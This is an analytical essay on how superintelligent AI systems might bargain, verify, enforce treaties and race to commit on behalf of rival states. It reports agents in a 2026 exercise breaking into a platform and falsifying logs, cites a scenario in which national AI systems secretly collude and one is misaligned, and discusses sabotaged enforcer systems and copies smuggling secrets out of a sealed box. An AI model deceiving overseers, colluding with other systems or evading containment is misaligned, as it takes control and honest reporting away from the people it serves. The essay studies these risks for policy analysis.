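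These results are only mildly encouraging for two states in a crisis. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match. After that, the agents mostly adapted to what they had seen in earlier matches, but states facing a first strike would have no earlier matches to learn from. The models are also well behind those of late 2026, and their skill at deceiving and detecting deception is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would perform. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) nevertheless treats language models as a practical substitute for exact proofs, since they can interpret another agent's program approximately.

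### How reliable must the reading be?

Even an imperfect ability to read each other's programs may be enough to make cheating unattractive. Suppose A plans to strike behind a peaceful-looking program, and B's system detects the plan with probability d. A gets 65 if the trick works and 50 if B catches it, so cheating yields 65 − 15d on average, compared with 60 for holding fire. A therefore prefers to be honest if d is more than one third. The threshold is the same for B.

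Duclaux and colleagues consider the other extreme, where each side can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the rival but acts differently. They prove that reading programs then adds nothing. Leaving aside random strategies, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which here means that both states strike. In their experiments with simple hand-written programs, cooperation increased with the amount of information the programs had about each other.

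States would need much better verification to avoid accidental wars than to discourage cheating. Suppose that each system reads the other correctly 88 percent of the time and strikes whenever it thinks it sees a hostile program. A can then expect about 58 points if it is honest and about 52 if it cheats, so it still does better by being honest. But the chance that at least one system attacks an honest rival by mistake is 1 − 0.88², or about 23 percent. The 88 percent figure is also optimistic, because it comes from a test in which nobody had designed the programs to fool the reader.

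### When silence gives the secret away

Now suppose that the states have no first-strike problem, but only B knows whether its army is weak, with a 40 percent chance of beating A's, or strong, with a 70 percent chance. A thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the army is strong, and makes one final offer. War would again leave each side 10 worse off, so a weak B would accept 30 and a strong B would hold out for 60.

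If A offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 when B is weak, but when B is strong they fight and A gets 20. The lower offer is worth 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 20 = 57.5 on average, so A makes it and accepts a 25 percent risk of war. A would make the lower offer as long as it thought B was less than 60 percent likely to be strong.

If B can prove its strength at no cost, a strong B has good reason to do so, since A will then offer at least 60 and nobody needs to fight. A will therefore conclude that a silent B is weak. The same logic works with many levels of strength. The strongest type of state proves its strength so that its rival doesn't mistake it for an average one. The second strongest is now the strongest of the types that remain silent, so it proves its strength too, and so on until only the weakest is left, and its rival can tell from its silence that it is weak.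 Economists call this *unraveling*, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Unraveling would help superintelligences a great deal, because they would share their secrets as soon as they could prove them.

Unraveling can fail for several reasons:

- A may not know whether B is able to prove anything. B's silence could then mean that its system lacks the means, which seems likely early on, when the two systems are unfamiliar with each other.
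- Proof may be expensive.
- Different types may want A to mistake them for each other, the weak to deter an attack and the strong to keep the advantage of surprise.
- Some contests give neither side a reason to speak. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), a workshop version of their paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss an auction in which both bidders pay their bids and only the higher bidder wins, much as both sides pay for an arms race. Each bidder privately values the prize somewhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium neither reveals its value, even though both could prove it. A bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.32 and can expect to gain 0.32. If the bidders could agree to reveal their values and let the higher one win with a tiny bid, it could expect almost 0.64.

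Proof can also reveal too much. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, the inspectors who assess a country's army also discover its weak point. Suppose B's weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places. If A attacks the right one, A gains 8 and B loses 15. If A attacks the wrong one, A loses 12. A won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 2 on average. But if a strong B lets the inspectors in, A will offer 60 and then attack the weak point, leaving B with 45. B can expect 60 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

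### Disclosure in exchange for a promise

*Conditional disclosure* means revealing private information only in exchange for a binding promise about how the other side will use it. In the example it could work like this:

1. A commits itself to giving B 62 if the inspectors find a strong army and 32 if they find a weak one. It also commits itself not to attack the weak point.
2. B's system checks that A is really bound.
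3. B lets the inspectors in, and they see both the army and the weak point.
4. A hands over the share it promised and leaves the weak point alone.

B gets 2 points more than it would without the deal, whether its army is strong or weak. A gets 68 points if B's army is weak and 38 if it is strong. That averages 60.5, which is better than the 57.5 A could expect from making a low offer and risking war, so A can agree before it knows what the inspectors will find. The extra points come from avoiding a 25 percent chance of a war that would destroy 20 points.

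DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players can use conditional commitments to make such a deal, with nobody gaining by backing out, if the outcome meets two conditions. It must be one that the players could reach together if they knew each other's secrets, and it must give each player at least as much as that player could expect if the others punished it and kept their secrets from it. Each player commits to disclose its secrets and carry out the deal if the others have made the agreed commitments, and to punish any player that hasn't and tell it nothing.

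The proof assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure, that commitments can depend on one another, and that the players share a random signal they all trust. It also assumes that they start with the same beliefs about how likely each secret is. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's human institutions nor today's AI systems have the transparency and commitment ability this requires. Their result shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but the players could still fail to coordinate on it.

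Conditional disclosure isn't necessary if B can prove the strength of its army without exposing the weak point, because ordinary unraveling would then be enough. Revealing only the strength may be difficult for a neural network that doesn't store its secrets separately from everything else.

### Copies in a sealed box

Clifton describes a state, B, whose strength depends on secret military technology. If B explains the technology to its rival, A, then A may copy it or find a defence, and a promise by A not to use the secret would be hard to trust. B would like A to learn only that B's chance of winning is 70 percent.

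DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each system could place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the box. They work out what the two systems' commitments require and report only that. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other side has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The box doesn't have to act as a mediator, because it needs no judgement. DiGiovanni and Clifton think that cryptographic methods for computing a joint result from several parties' private data, without showing the data to anyone, might help.

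A can learn something secret even from a single number. If A expected B's chance to be 40 percent and the copies report 70, A learns that B is hiding something important and will start looking for it. Both states also have to trust the box, and a superintelligent copy might find a way to smuggle out information that the box's designers had not thought of. Reading B's copy shows A at most what the copy believes. B could have given it false records of a weapon that doesn't exist or doesn't work, so A would probably want physical evidence as well.

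### Lotteries and simulated war

Once the two sides agree on the odds, they can divide the prize accordingly, or draw lots if they can't divide it. In Clifton's version, the state with the secret technology discloses it in exchange for its rival's promise not to use the secret against it and to settle the dispute by a lottery that matches the disclosing state's real chance of winning a war.

Each state's odds of winning may be hard to calculate because they depend on how two secret war plans would interact. The copies could instead simulate the war inside the box. If the simulation is faithful, running it once and giving the prize to the winner amounts to a lottery in which each state has the same chance as in a real war. Running it a thousand times would show the odds to within about 3 percentage points, and the states could then divide the prize accordingly.

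Agreeing on the simulator is the hard part. It would need assumptions about weapons that no one has used in battle and about how long civilians would put up with the war, and each state would prefer the assumptions that favoured it. But the simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. In the original example, A's real chance of winning is 60 percent and the bargaining range runs from 50 to 70. The simulation could be wrong by almost 10 percentage points in either direction, and both states would still prefer its result to fighting.

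Willingness to fight may be harder to simulate than strength. Clifton suggests that in very complex civilisations it might depend on factors that no one can summarise, so discovering it would require resource-intensive simulations of what they would do in many hypothetical situations. He has the far future in mind, but a state's superintelligence might also be unable to say in advance how much destruction it would accept. If the crisis left enough time to run the simulations, and they used up less than the 20 points that the war would destroy, the two states could share the savings.

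## Could the systems make an agreement that neither state can break?

Even if two systems work out a division that both states prefer to war, the states still have to keep to it. No court can force a great power to honour an agreement the way a domestic court can enforce a contract. States keep most treaties because they want the benefits to continue or worry about their reputations, but these reasons may not be enough when a state could win everything by cheating once.

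The problem is worst when power is shifting. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today over a prize worth 100 points, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. B is growing, and next year A's chance will be only 30 percent. B offers A 55 points permanently in exchange for peace. But next year B could expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 points from war, so it will no longer be satisfied with 45. A can count on at most 40 points if it waits, but can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from attacking now. A therefore attacks, although both states would have preferred the 55–45 split.

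An enforcer could prevent this war by making B's promise binding. It would have to cut B's chance of winning a war next year from 70 percent to below 55 percent, which would make war worth less than 45 to B. No international body has the forces to do this to a great power. The United Nations Security Council can authorise military action, but each of its five permanent members can veto action against itself.

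### Handing hard power to an AI

An AI system might become the missing enforcer. Carl Shulman's *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009) is an early statement of the idea. *Freeing Thucydides*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, takes it much further. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake the leading one. The post credits the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris with the thought that AI could end such traps, and calls its own argument speculative. The argument runs as follows:

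1. AGI may speed up growth so much that one state outgrows all the others and dominates them.
2. If that doesn't happen, and nobody can be sure who would win, rivalry is costly for everyone. Each state would gain from an agreement to give up its *hard power*, meaning its ability to use force, in exchange for a share of the future.
3. States have not made such agreements because a state that disarms can't rely on its neighbours' promises, and because states hide the information they would need to find a fair deal.
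4. An enforcer that could detect and punish cheating, and could safely receive each side's secrets, would remove both obstacles.
5. An AI system could be this enforcer, because it could come with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely.

Whether one state wins or all of them sign the agreement, a single power ends up holding the world's weapons. If that power is an AI system, it could stay in place forever, because it wouldn't age or have outside rivals.

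The second and third steps come mostly from Fearon's and Powell's theory of war. The post supports the fourth with the examples of the American states, which handed their hard power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union, which gave up some sovereignty in exchange for enforced cooperation. Neither case is a close match. The EU has no army that could coerce a member, and Britain left it in 2020. Eleven American states tried to leave the union in 1860 and 1861, and the federal government brought them back only through a war that killed more than 600,000 people. An enforcer with hard power can hold a union together, but members may fight it while they still have their own forces.

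The fifth step needs a guarantee that AI developers cannot yet give. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide the break-in. An enforcer that controlled weapons would have to be far more reliable than those agents were.

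*Freeing Thucydides* lists several ways its argument could fail. States might forbid their systems to bargain. According to the post, leaders could get around such a ban by negotiating directly or through other systems, unless a state had already irrevocably committed to making no deals. Systems that value each other's losses might also have nothing to gain from peace. The post describes such systems as contrived, though strategic delegation or competitive training could produce them.

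Verification might also fail, because any method of checking a system must itself be checked. The post argues that the two sides need only enough certainty to make the deal better than the alternative, and that hiding things on a large scale is difficult. AI systems could also be easier to inspect than human institutions, since two states could read the weights of each other's systems or hold the weights in joint custody. The post suggests, without much confidence, that sufficiently powerful systems could construct the deals.

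Leaders would then have to trust the result. According to the post, this trust would develop as armies and economies automate, because the systems explaining the deal to a leader would be the ones already running critical functions. Such trust makes leaders more likely to accept a deal, but it doesn't make the deal safer. A leader who depends on AI systems for everything has no independent way to judge their advice. Building trust and checking the deal could also take so long that one state gains a decisive advantage first.

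### Do higher stakes make a deal more likely?

According to the post, faster change makes promises harder to keep, but it also raises the stakes, which puts more pressure on everyone to negotiate. A commenter objects that as the stakes rise, states may find the uncertainty about who would win intolerable, and that "the situation ends in fire". The commenter asks whether AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the risk of one side taking everything, a question the post doesn't settle.

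The bargaining model partly supports the commenter. If the prize grows from 100 to 1,000 and war still costs each side only 10, A can expect 590 from war and B can expect 390. The bargaining range for A's share then runs from 590 to 610, which is 2 percent of the prize instead of 20 percent. If A's estimate of its own chance of winning is more than 2 percentage points higher than B's estimate of A's chance, no deal satisfies both. A first-strike advantage that was harmless with the smaller prize also becomes dangerous. If attacking first shifts the odds by 5 percentage points, A could expect 640 from attacking first and B could expect 440 from doing the same. These add up to 1,080, which is more than the whole prize.

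If the losses from war also grew tenfold, the range would regain its old width. The room for a deal therefore depends on whether AI increases the losses from war as fast as it increases the value of winning. There would be plenty of room if war would devastate both countries, but very little if one state could permanently disable its rival with a quick and nearly bloodless cyberattack, however high the stakes.

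### Building a joint successor

A *joint successor* is a new AI system that both sides design to carry out their agreement and to replace their separate systems. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, American and Chinese systems propose one called Consensus-1 as the enforcer of a peace treaty, though in the story they have secretly struck a bargain of their own. The procedure could have four steps:

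1. **Agree the terms.** The two systems settle the division of the prize, the limits on weapons and research, the penalties for breaches and the way to amend the rules. They have to be more thorough than human diplomats, because the successor may apply the text long after anyone can correct it.
2. **Design the successor together.** Both systems examine all of its code, its training data and the goals it should have. They can make it easy for both to read, which independently trained systems may not be.
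3. **Verify it.** Each side could repeat the training on its own computers and check that it gets the same weights, provided that the designers have removed all randomness from the process. A match would show that nobody had altered the weights afterwards. If one side had hidden a flaw in the agreed training data, however, the flaw would appear in both copies.
4. **Replace the old systems in stages.** The successor takes over a small part of each state's computers, factories and weapons, then a little more, until it runs everything that could be used to fight.

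The successor must be able to use force to punish a breach. In a comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the successor, Consensus-1, has a robotic police force that acts against anyone who breaks the treaty by taking resources.

The last step is meant to make backing out harder over time. *AI 2027* claims that if a state defects when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it must also fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure already loyal to the treaty.

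In a simple model, each state starts with 50 of the world's 100 units of military strength, and its chance of winning a war equals the share of the total that it commands. Once the successor has taken over 30 percent of each state's forces, a state that defects has only 35 units left. It faces the rival's 35 units and the successor's 30, so its chance of winning has dropped from 50 to 35 percent.

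Suppose that a surprise attack adds 15 percentage points to the attacker's chance, war costs each side 10 points, and peace gives each side 50. Before the replacement begins, a surprise attack is worth 65 − 10 = 55, which is more than peace, so both states are tempted to attack. At the 30 percent stage it is worth only 50 − 10 = 40. The temptation ends once the replacement is more than 10 percent complete. The claim in *AI 2027* therefore holds in this model for an agreement that is well under way, but it doesn't explain how the states would get through the first 10 percent of the replacement, when the successor is still too weak to protect either state.

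### Hidden data centres, sabotage and unequal stages

The model so far assumes that both states hand over control honestly and at the same pace. The table shows what percentage of total strength a state would command if it cheated in various ways.

| Situation | Start | 30% replaced | 60% replaced | Fully replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both states are honest | 50 | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| The defector has hidden 15 extra units | 57 | 43 | 30 | 13 |
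| Only the rival has replaced anything | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The successor secretly obeys the defector | 50 | 65 | 80 | 100 |

A hidden data centre lengthens the dangerous early period. With 15 extra units, a state would be tempted to attack until the replacement was about 27 percent complete. The state would control only 13 percent of the total when the replacement was finished, but that share could still be dangerous, because the hidden computers could be running a copy of its old superintelligence, which might invent a weapon that nobody had planned for.

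The successor could do the same research with far more computers, unless the treaty forbade it. Two nervous states might well want a ban, because a successor that keeps learning and inventing is harder to predict. A ban would make them safer from the successor but more vulnerable to anyone who had kept a secret laboratory. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and give off heat, though better algorithms could let a cheater use a smaller one.

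Sabotaging the successor is much worse than hiding computers. If one state has secretly arranged for the successor to obey it, every stage of the replacement makes that state stronger, so its best strategy is to behave perfectly until the replacement is finished. The other state therefore can't treat months of good behaviour as evidence that the successor is honest. It could keep some of its old systems as a safeguard, but the saboteur would ask to do the same, and then neither would have given up its ability to fight.

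Stages can also be unequal. Suppose A has handed over 30 percent and B nothing. If the successor fights for A, an attack by B has the same 50 percent chance of success as at the start, but B doesn't have to fight any of its own infrastructure. If the successor stands aside, B's 50 units face only A's remaining 35, so B's chance rises to about 59 percent.

The two states could keep such gaps small by taking turns and handing over a little at a time. They would still have to agree on what counts as handing over 30 percent. A might hand over civilian servers and warehouses first and its missile bases last. Each state knows best which of its assets matter in a war, so each could make its early concessions look larger than they were.

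### Letting each state keep its own system

A less drastic plan keeps both systems but limits what they will do. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose agents that loyally follow their principals' instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. The treaty might, for example, forbid cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or limit uncontrollably rapid AI research by AI systems. If A's government ordered such an attack, its system would refuse.

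Maas and Olasunkanmi see several problems with ordinary treaties on advanced AI. Inspectors who check whether a state is using its agents lawfully may learn its secrets. A state that promises to share the benefits of AI may later stop sharing them. Agents may also find loopholes in the text, with or without orders from their government. Treaty-following agents could help with all of these problems. If inspectors could confirm that an agent follows the treaty, they would have less need to watch everything it does.

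The weakness is that A still controls its system, so it could retrain the system to ignore the treaty or secretly build another that had never learned to follow it. In the first-strike example from the previous section, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the rival has more than a one in three chance of noticing in time. States might be able to detect large changes to a known system that reliably, but it would be harder to detect a system they didn't suspect existed.

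A treaty also needs an interpreter. Two loyal systems could each read an unclear clause in their own state's favour, and each could then believe the other side had broken the agreement first. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having the agents apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how to interpret international agreements, or giving a treaty its own rules and a special court or arbitrator. Arbitration works only if it is faster than the crisis. A joint successor avoids conflicting readings because it gives only one, but for the same reason neither state can easily correct its mistakes.

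Maas and Olasunkanmi also want the law to attribute an agent's actions to the state that deployed it, so that a government would be responsible for what its system did. They say the framework depends on solving the remaining technical, legal and political problems. The framework does not address agents that private companies deploy, which could matter a great deal if companies own the most capable systems.

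States could be more willing to try treaty-following systems than a joint successor because they are easier to abandon. A government that regretted the treaty could withdraw without fighting its own infrastructure. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small agreements will grow into comprehensive ones, possibly very fast, because everyone would prefer to rule out hard power permanently if they could agree on terms. States that had happily signed a treaty they could leave might still be afraid of a permanent one.

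### Who gains from a permanent settlement?

The terms of a settlement depend on which state is stronger when they sign it. In the example at the start of this section, A has a 60 percent chance of winning today and 30 percent next year. If the two states always agree on the midpoint of the bargaining range, A gets 60 points by signing today and 30 by signing next year. B could renegotiate an ordinary treaty once it had overtaken A, but a permanent one would hold B to terms set while A was ahead. B therefore has a reason to delay, and A to insist on signing at once.

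The weaker side may get very little. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the American superintelligence is more capable than the Chinese one and has more computers. The United States gives the Chinese system some resources in the depths of space in return for its cooperation now. The Chinese system is misaligned (it doesn't have the goals its makers wanted), so even this small share might not go to China's people.

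States could reduce this risk by making a deal before they know who will be stronger. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares two futures. In one, early agreements are backed by AI systems that can bind themselves and by outside enforcers. In the other, nobody makes an agreement, and one major power eventually pulls ahead. By then it is too late for the others to negotiate, so they get nothing.

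An early deal works like insurance. Suppose two states each have an even chance of ending up with everything or nothing. Each values the whole of the future at 100 and half of it at 90, because half is already more than its people could use. An equal split is therefore worth 90 to each state, compared with 50 for the gamble. A state that felt sure of winning would be less interested, so the best time for such a deal is while both sides are uncertain.

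An early deal also has a drawback, because the people who make it know less about what they are giving up. A mistake in a permanent treaty could affect every later generation. The states could let the treaty expire after 50 years, but then each would spend the final years preparing for what came next, and the problem of broken promises would return. They could instead allow changes that both sides accept. This is safer but gives a veto to whichever side benefits from the existing terms.

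A commenter on *Freeing Thucydides* argues that binding deals would make a very good future more likely by weakening the evolutionary pressures that could otherwise push societies towards outcomes nobody wants. The post notes that parties who value a flexible future could settle the question of hard power and leave cultural change open. Whether they would do so depends on who is negotiating.

*Freeing Thucydides* warns that systems loyal to leaders could make a permanent deal at everyone else's expense. A common enforcer would make this worse than ordinary collusion between rulers. Today a ruler who loses the army's support can fall, but an enforcer with a duty to preserve the signatories' governments would put down a revolt in either country.

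Even a term that sounds protective could have this effect. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a treaty might forbid AI agents to support coups against governments that are "democratically elected or simply incumbent". Such a ban would defend the voters' choice where a government was elected, but if it covered every incumbent it would also help dictators. People would have more say if their legislatures had to approve the treaty and could read the successor's rules before it took power. States outside the talks would have no such protection.

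### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China began with a much more modest arrangement. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. China's has nearly the same content but calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the American title doesn't mean that the talks are about systems far beyond human ability.

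On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgement in command of the technology, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

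Experts who spoke to VOA expected the channel to cover events such as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. The channel could stop a state from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't bind either state.

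Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that no major operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was less specific. The news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

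That same week, the two governments were still far from accepting a common enforcer. Interfax-Ukraine reported that Trump, in a speech at the summit, rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips rented in data centres abroad. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Their next meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

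The rule on human involvement could also conflict with a joint successor. If the successor attacked without asking a human first when a state broke the treaty, that would be the kind of operation Bessent said both leaders had ruled out. Requiring both governments' approval would satisfy the rule but let the state that broke the treaty veto its own punishment. Treaty-following systems fit the rule better, because they enforce an agreement by refusing orders and never have to attack.

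## Would the systems race to commit themselves first?

A system that can bind itself to a treaty can also bind itself to a demand. If it does, its rival has to choose between giving in and fighting.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could end up in the same position. In a *commitment race*, each side tries to bind itself to a demand before the other does, and both can end up bound to incompatible demands.

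Suppose A and B are equally strong, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100 points, and war would cost each side 30. War is then worth 20 to each. A can sign a treaty that gives it a certain 50, or it can commit itself to demanding 70. If B yields, B gets 30, which is still better for it than war. If B has also committed itself to 70, they fight and A gets 20. When A thinks B will yield with probability q, committing is worth

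70q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 50q,

which is more than 50 if q is above 0.6. If A puts q at 0.7, it expects 55 from committing, so it commits. If B reasons in the same way about A, it commits too. They fight and get 20 each, although the treaty would have given each of them 50.

A can't count on getting 50 while B is free to commit itself first. The table shows all four cases, with A's payoff first.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 70 |
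| --- | --- | --- |
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| A commits to 70 | 70, 30 | 20, 20 |

A does better by committing now unless it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to commit. If each state commits with a probability of exactly two-thirds, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. They then go to war 44 percent of the time, and each gets about 37 points on average.

Binding promises prevented war in the earlier examples because each state promised to take less than it could have seized. Here each state binds itself to refuse anything less than its demand, which rules out deals both would have preferred to war.

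Damaging fights over threats are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might be worse at avoiding them. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might only need to alter its code. Some systems may be hard to retaliate against, and a system with few powerful neighbours has less reason to protect its reputation.

### Two ideas of a fair share

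A race can end in war even if neither system is trying to exploit the other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other defines it by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

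The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are rules for dividing the gains from a deal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

The two rules often agree, but they differ if, for example, war would leave both states with nothing and B has no use for more than 50 of the 100 points. Nash's rule gives each state 50, because 50 × 50 = 2,500 is the largest product available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A about 67 and B about 33, so that each gets two-thirds of its best possible outcome.

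If A's system follows Kalai and Smorodinsky and B's follows Nash, A asks for 67 and B for 50. Each sees its own demand as fair and the other's as bullying, and they go to war over 17 points. If each system had adopted the other's rule, A would have asked for 50 and B for 33, leaving 17 points unclaimed. They clash only when each holds the rule that favours its own state. A system built to advance that state's interests might well find that rule more convincing.

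### Why knowing more may not help

According to Kokotajlo, the outcome of a commitment race depends on what each side has learned about the other when it makes its choice, so the side that acts first does not necessarily win. If A's system correctly predicts in February that B will commit itself in June, it may give way in March.

Kokotajlo worries about *consequentialists*, his term for agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in and give in to credible threats themselves. In the example, B could commit itself to demanding 79, and a consequentialist system on A's side would accept 21 because war is worth only 20 to A.

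If A's system could not find out about B's commitment, B would gain nothing by making it. A might therefore prefer not to know, like a driver in Chicken who puts on a blindfold to avoid seeing the other driver throw out his steering wheel. The blindfold protects him only if the other driver notices it in time. A state could try something similar by forbidding its system to study how the rival bargains until it had settled its own policy. But a superintelligence analysing the rival's forces for other reasons might work out the rival's commitments anyway.

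Each system also has a reason to think for longer, since a hasty commitment may be a bad one. Kokotajlo expects that the pressure to move early will too often lead systems to commit sooner than would be best for both, when they may be less wise than they would be a little later. He hopes, but would not rely on it, that a system that falls for "commit now, before it's too late" would fall for many other silly arguments too, and so be too foolish to be dangerous. He describes his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", and nobody has observed such a race between advanced AI systems.

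### An easy problem for a superintelligence?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 blog post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that there is little real time pressure, because a system can deliberate for as long as it likes before it looks at the other's commitment. It can then choose a demand close to the obvious fair split and attach a graded punishment to it.

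In the post's example, two sides each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. As each side loses more, it destroys more, until both have 47 percent. Their demands overlapped by 2 points and 6 points were wasted, which is still much better than a war. Without the extra half point, a side could demand 70 percent in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30, and lose nothing if it guessed wrong.

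The same rule leaves both sides with little when the overlap is large. If both sides demanded 60, each would end up with 20, as much as in the war above. If both demanded 67, nothing would be left. The method therefore works only if each system can guess roughly what the other will consider fair.

The author soon became less confident, first putting the chance of success at 75 percent and then reporting a possibly fatal flaw. A system could make an exception to its policy and give way to any rival that committed itself before it could have known about the exception. This wouldn't encourage such rivals, since they didn't know about the exception when they committed, and it would avoid a fight with them. But if intelligent systems reason like this, a party that commits itself early and in ignorance wins after all.

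Much of this debate concerns distant civilisations that learn about each other only through simulations and can choose when to do so. Two states in a crisis, however, may have only days, and they often announce their demands publicly.

### Refusing at random

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a way to make unfair demands unprofitable without always fighting over them. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains it using the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose the players are dividing 100 and B thinks 50 each is fair, but A offers B 40 and keeps 60. B accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so A gets slightly less than 50 on average and gains nothing by demanding 60. B doesn't refuse every time, because A may have made an honest mistake about what is fair.

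When war is worth 20 to each side, A still gets something after a refusal, so B has to refuse more often. B can accept a demand for 60 just under 75 percent of the time and a demand for 70 just under 60 percent of the time. The second figure matches the threshold in the treaty example, where A does better to sign if it knows that B will yield to a demand for 70 less than 60 percent of the time.

Yudkowsky's rule limits the damage from honest disagreement but doesn't remove it. In the example with two ideas of fairness, where war leaves both sides with nothing, suppose A's system insists on 67 because it believes this is fair. B's system thinks 50 is fair, so it follows the rule by accepting just under 75 percent of the time. That leaves a slightly more than 25 percent chance of war, even though neither system is asking for more than it thinks is fair.

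The rule also can't deter a rival that has already committed itself. If A is bound to demand 70, B gets 30 by yielding and 20 by refusing, so refusing 40 percent of the time lowers B's average payoff by 4 points. A consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense would always yield instead. To deter A, B needs a system that will refuse even when refusing no longer does any good, and A has to know this before it commits itself. B's government might also be tempted to draw again if the random draw came up "refuse". If A expects that, the rule won't deter it.

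### Commitments with a way out

Another idea is to build commitments in layers. A's system could commit to demanding 60, but fall back to 50 if it finds that B has made an incompatible demand.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2026, gives an example in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent. Neither can immediately check what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they discover the clash. A commitment with a way out would avoid this, but the rival could exploit it by demanding more. If system A will back down from any clash, system B can demand 75 percent, so A may decide that it is safer to leave no way out.

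A could promise to lower its demand only if B does the same. Two systems that each demand 60 but make this promise would settle on 50–50, and a rival that refused to lower its demand would gain nothing from A's promise. But the two systems also have to agree on the fallback. If A would fall back to 55 and B to 50, their demands still total more than 100 and they clash again. Adding a third layer of demands can lead to the same problem.

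### Safe Pareto improvements

The two sides can make a clash between their demands less harmful without changing the demands themselves. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, separated by a desert. Neither cared about the desert until geologists found oil there. Now both want to annex it, but they fear a war if both insist. Oesterheld and Conitzer study players who hand such decisions to representatives whose strategic skill they trust.

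The payoffs in the table above can apply to this story. Each representative can either send troops to claim 70 percent of the oil or stay flexible. If both send troops, the countries go to war and each gets 20.

Now suppose both countries change their instructions. The representatives may send only unarmed surveyors, but they must choose as if a clash between surveyors were as bad as a war. In reality, a clash only delays the drilling for years, which leaves each country with 30.

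| What the representatives do | Payoffs with troops | Payoffs with surveyors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both stay flexible | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Only Aliceland presses its claim | 70, 30 | 70, 30 |
| Only Bobbesia presses its claim | 30, 70 | 30, 70 |
| Both press their claims | 20, 20 | 30, 30 |

The representatives see the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Three of the outcomes are unchanged and the fourth is better for both countries. If the representatives would have clashed 44 percent of the time, each country gains about 4 points on average. Neither country has to know this figure to see that it can't end up worse off.

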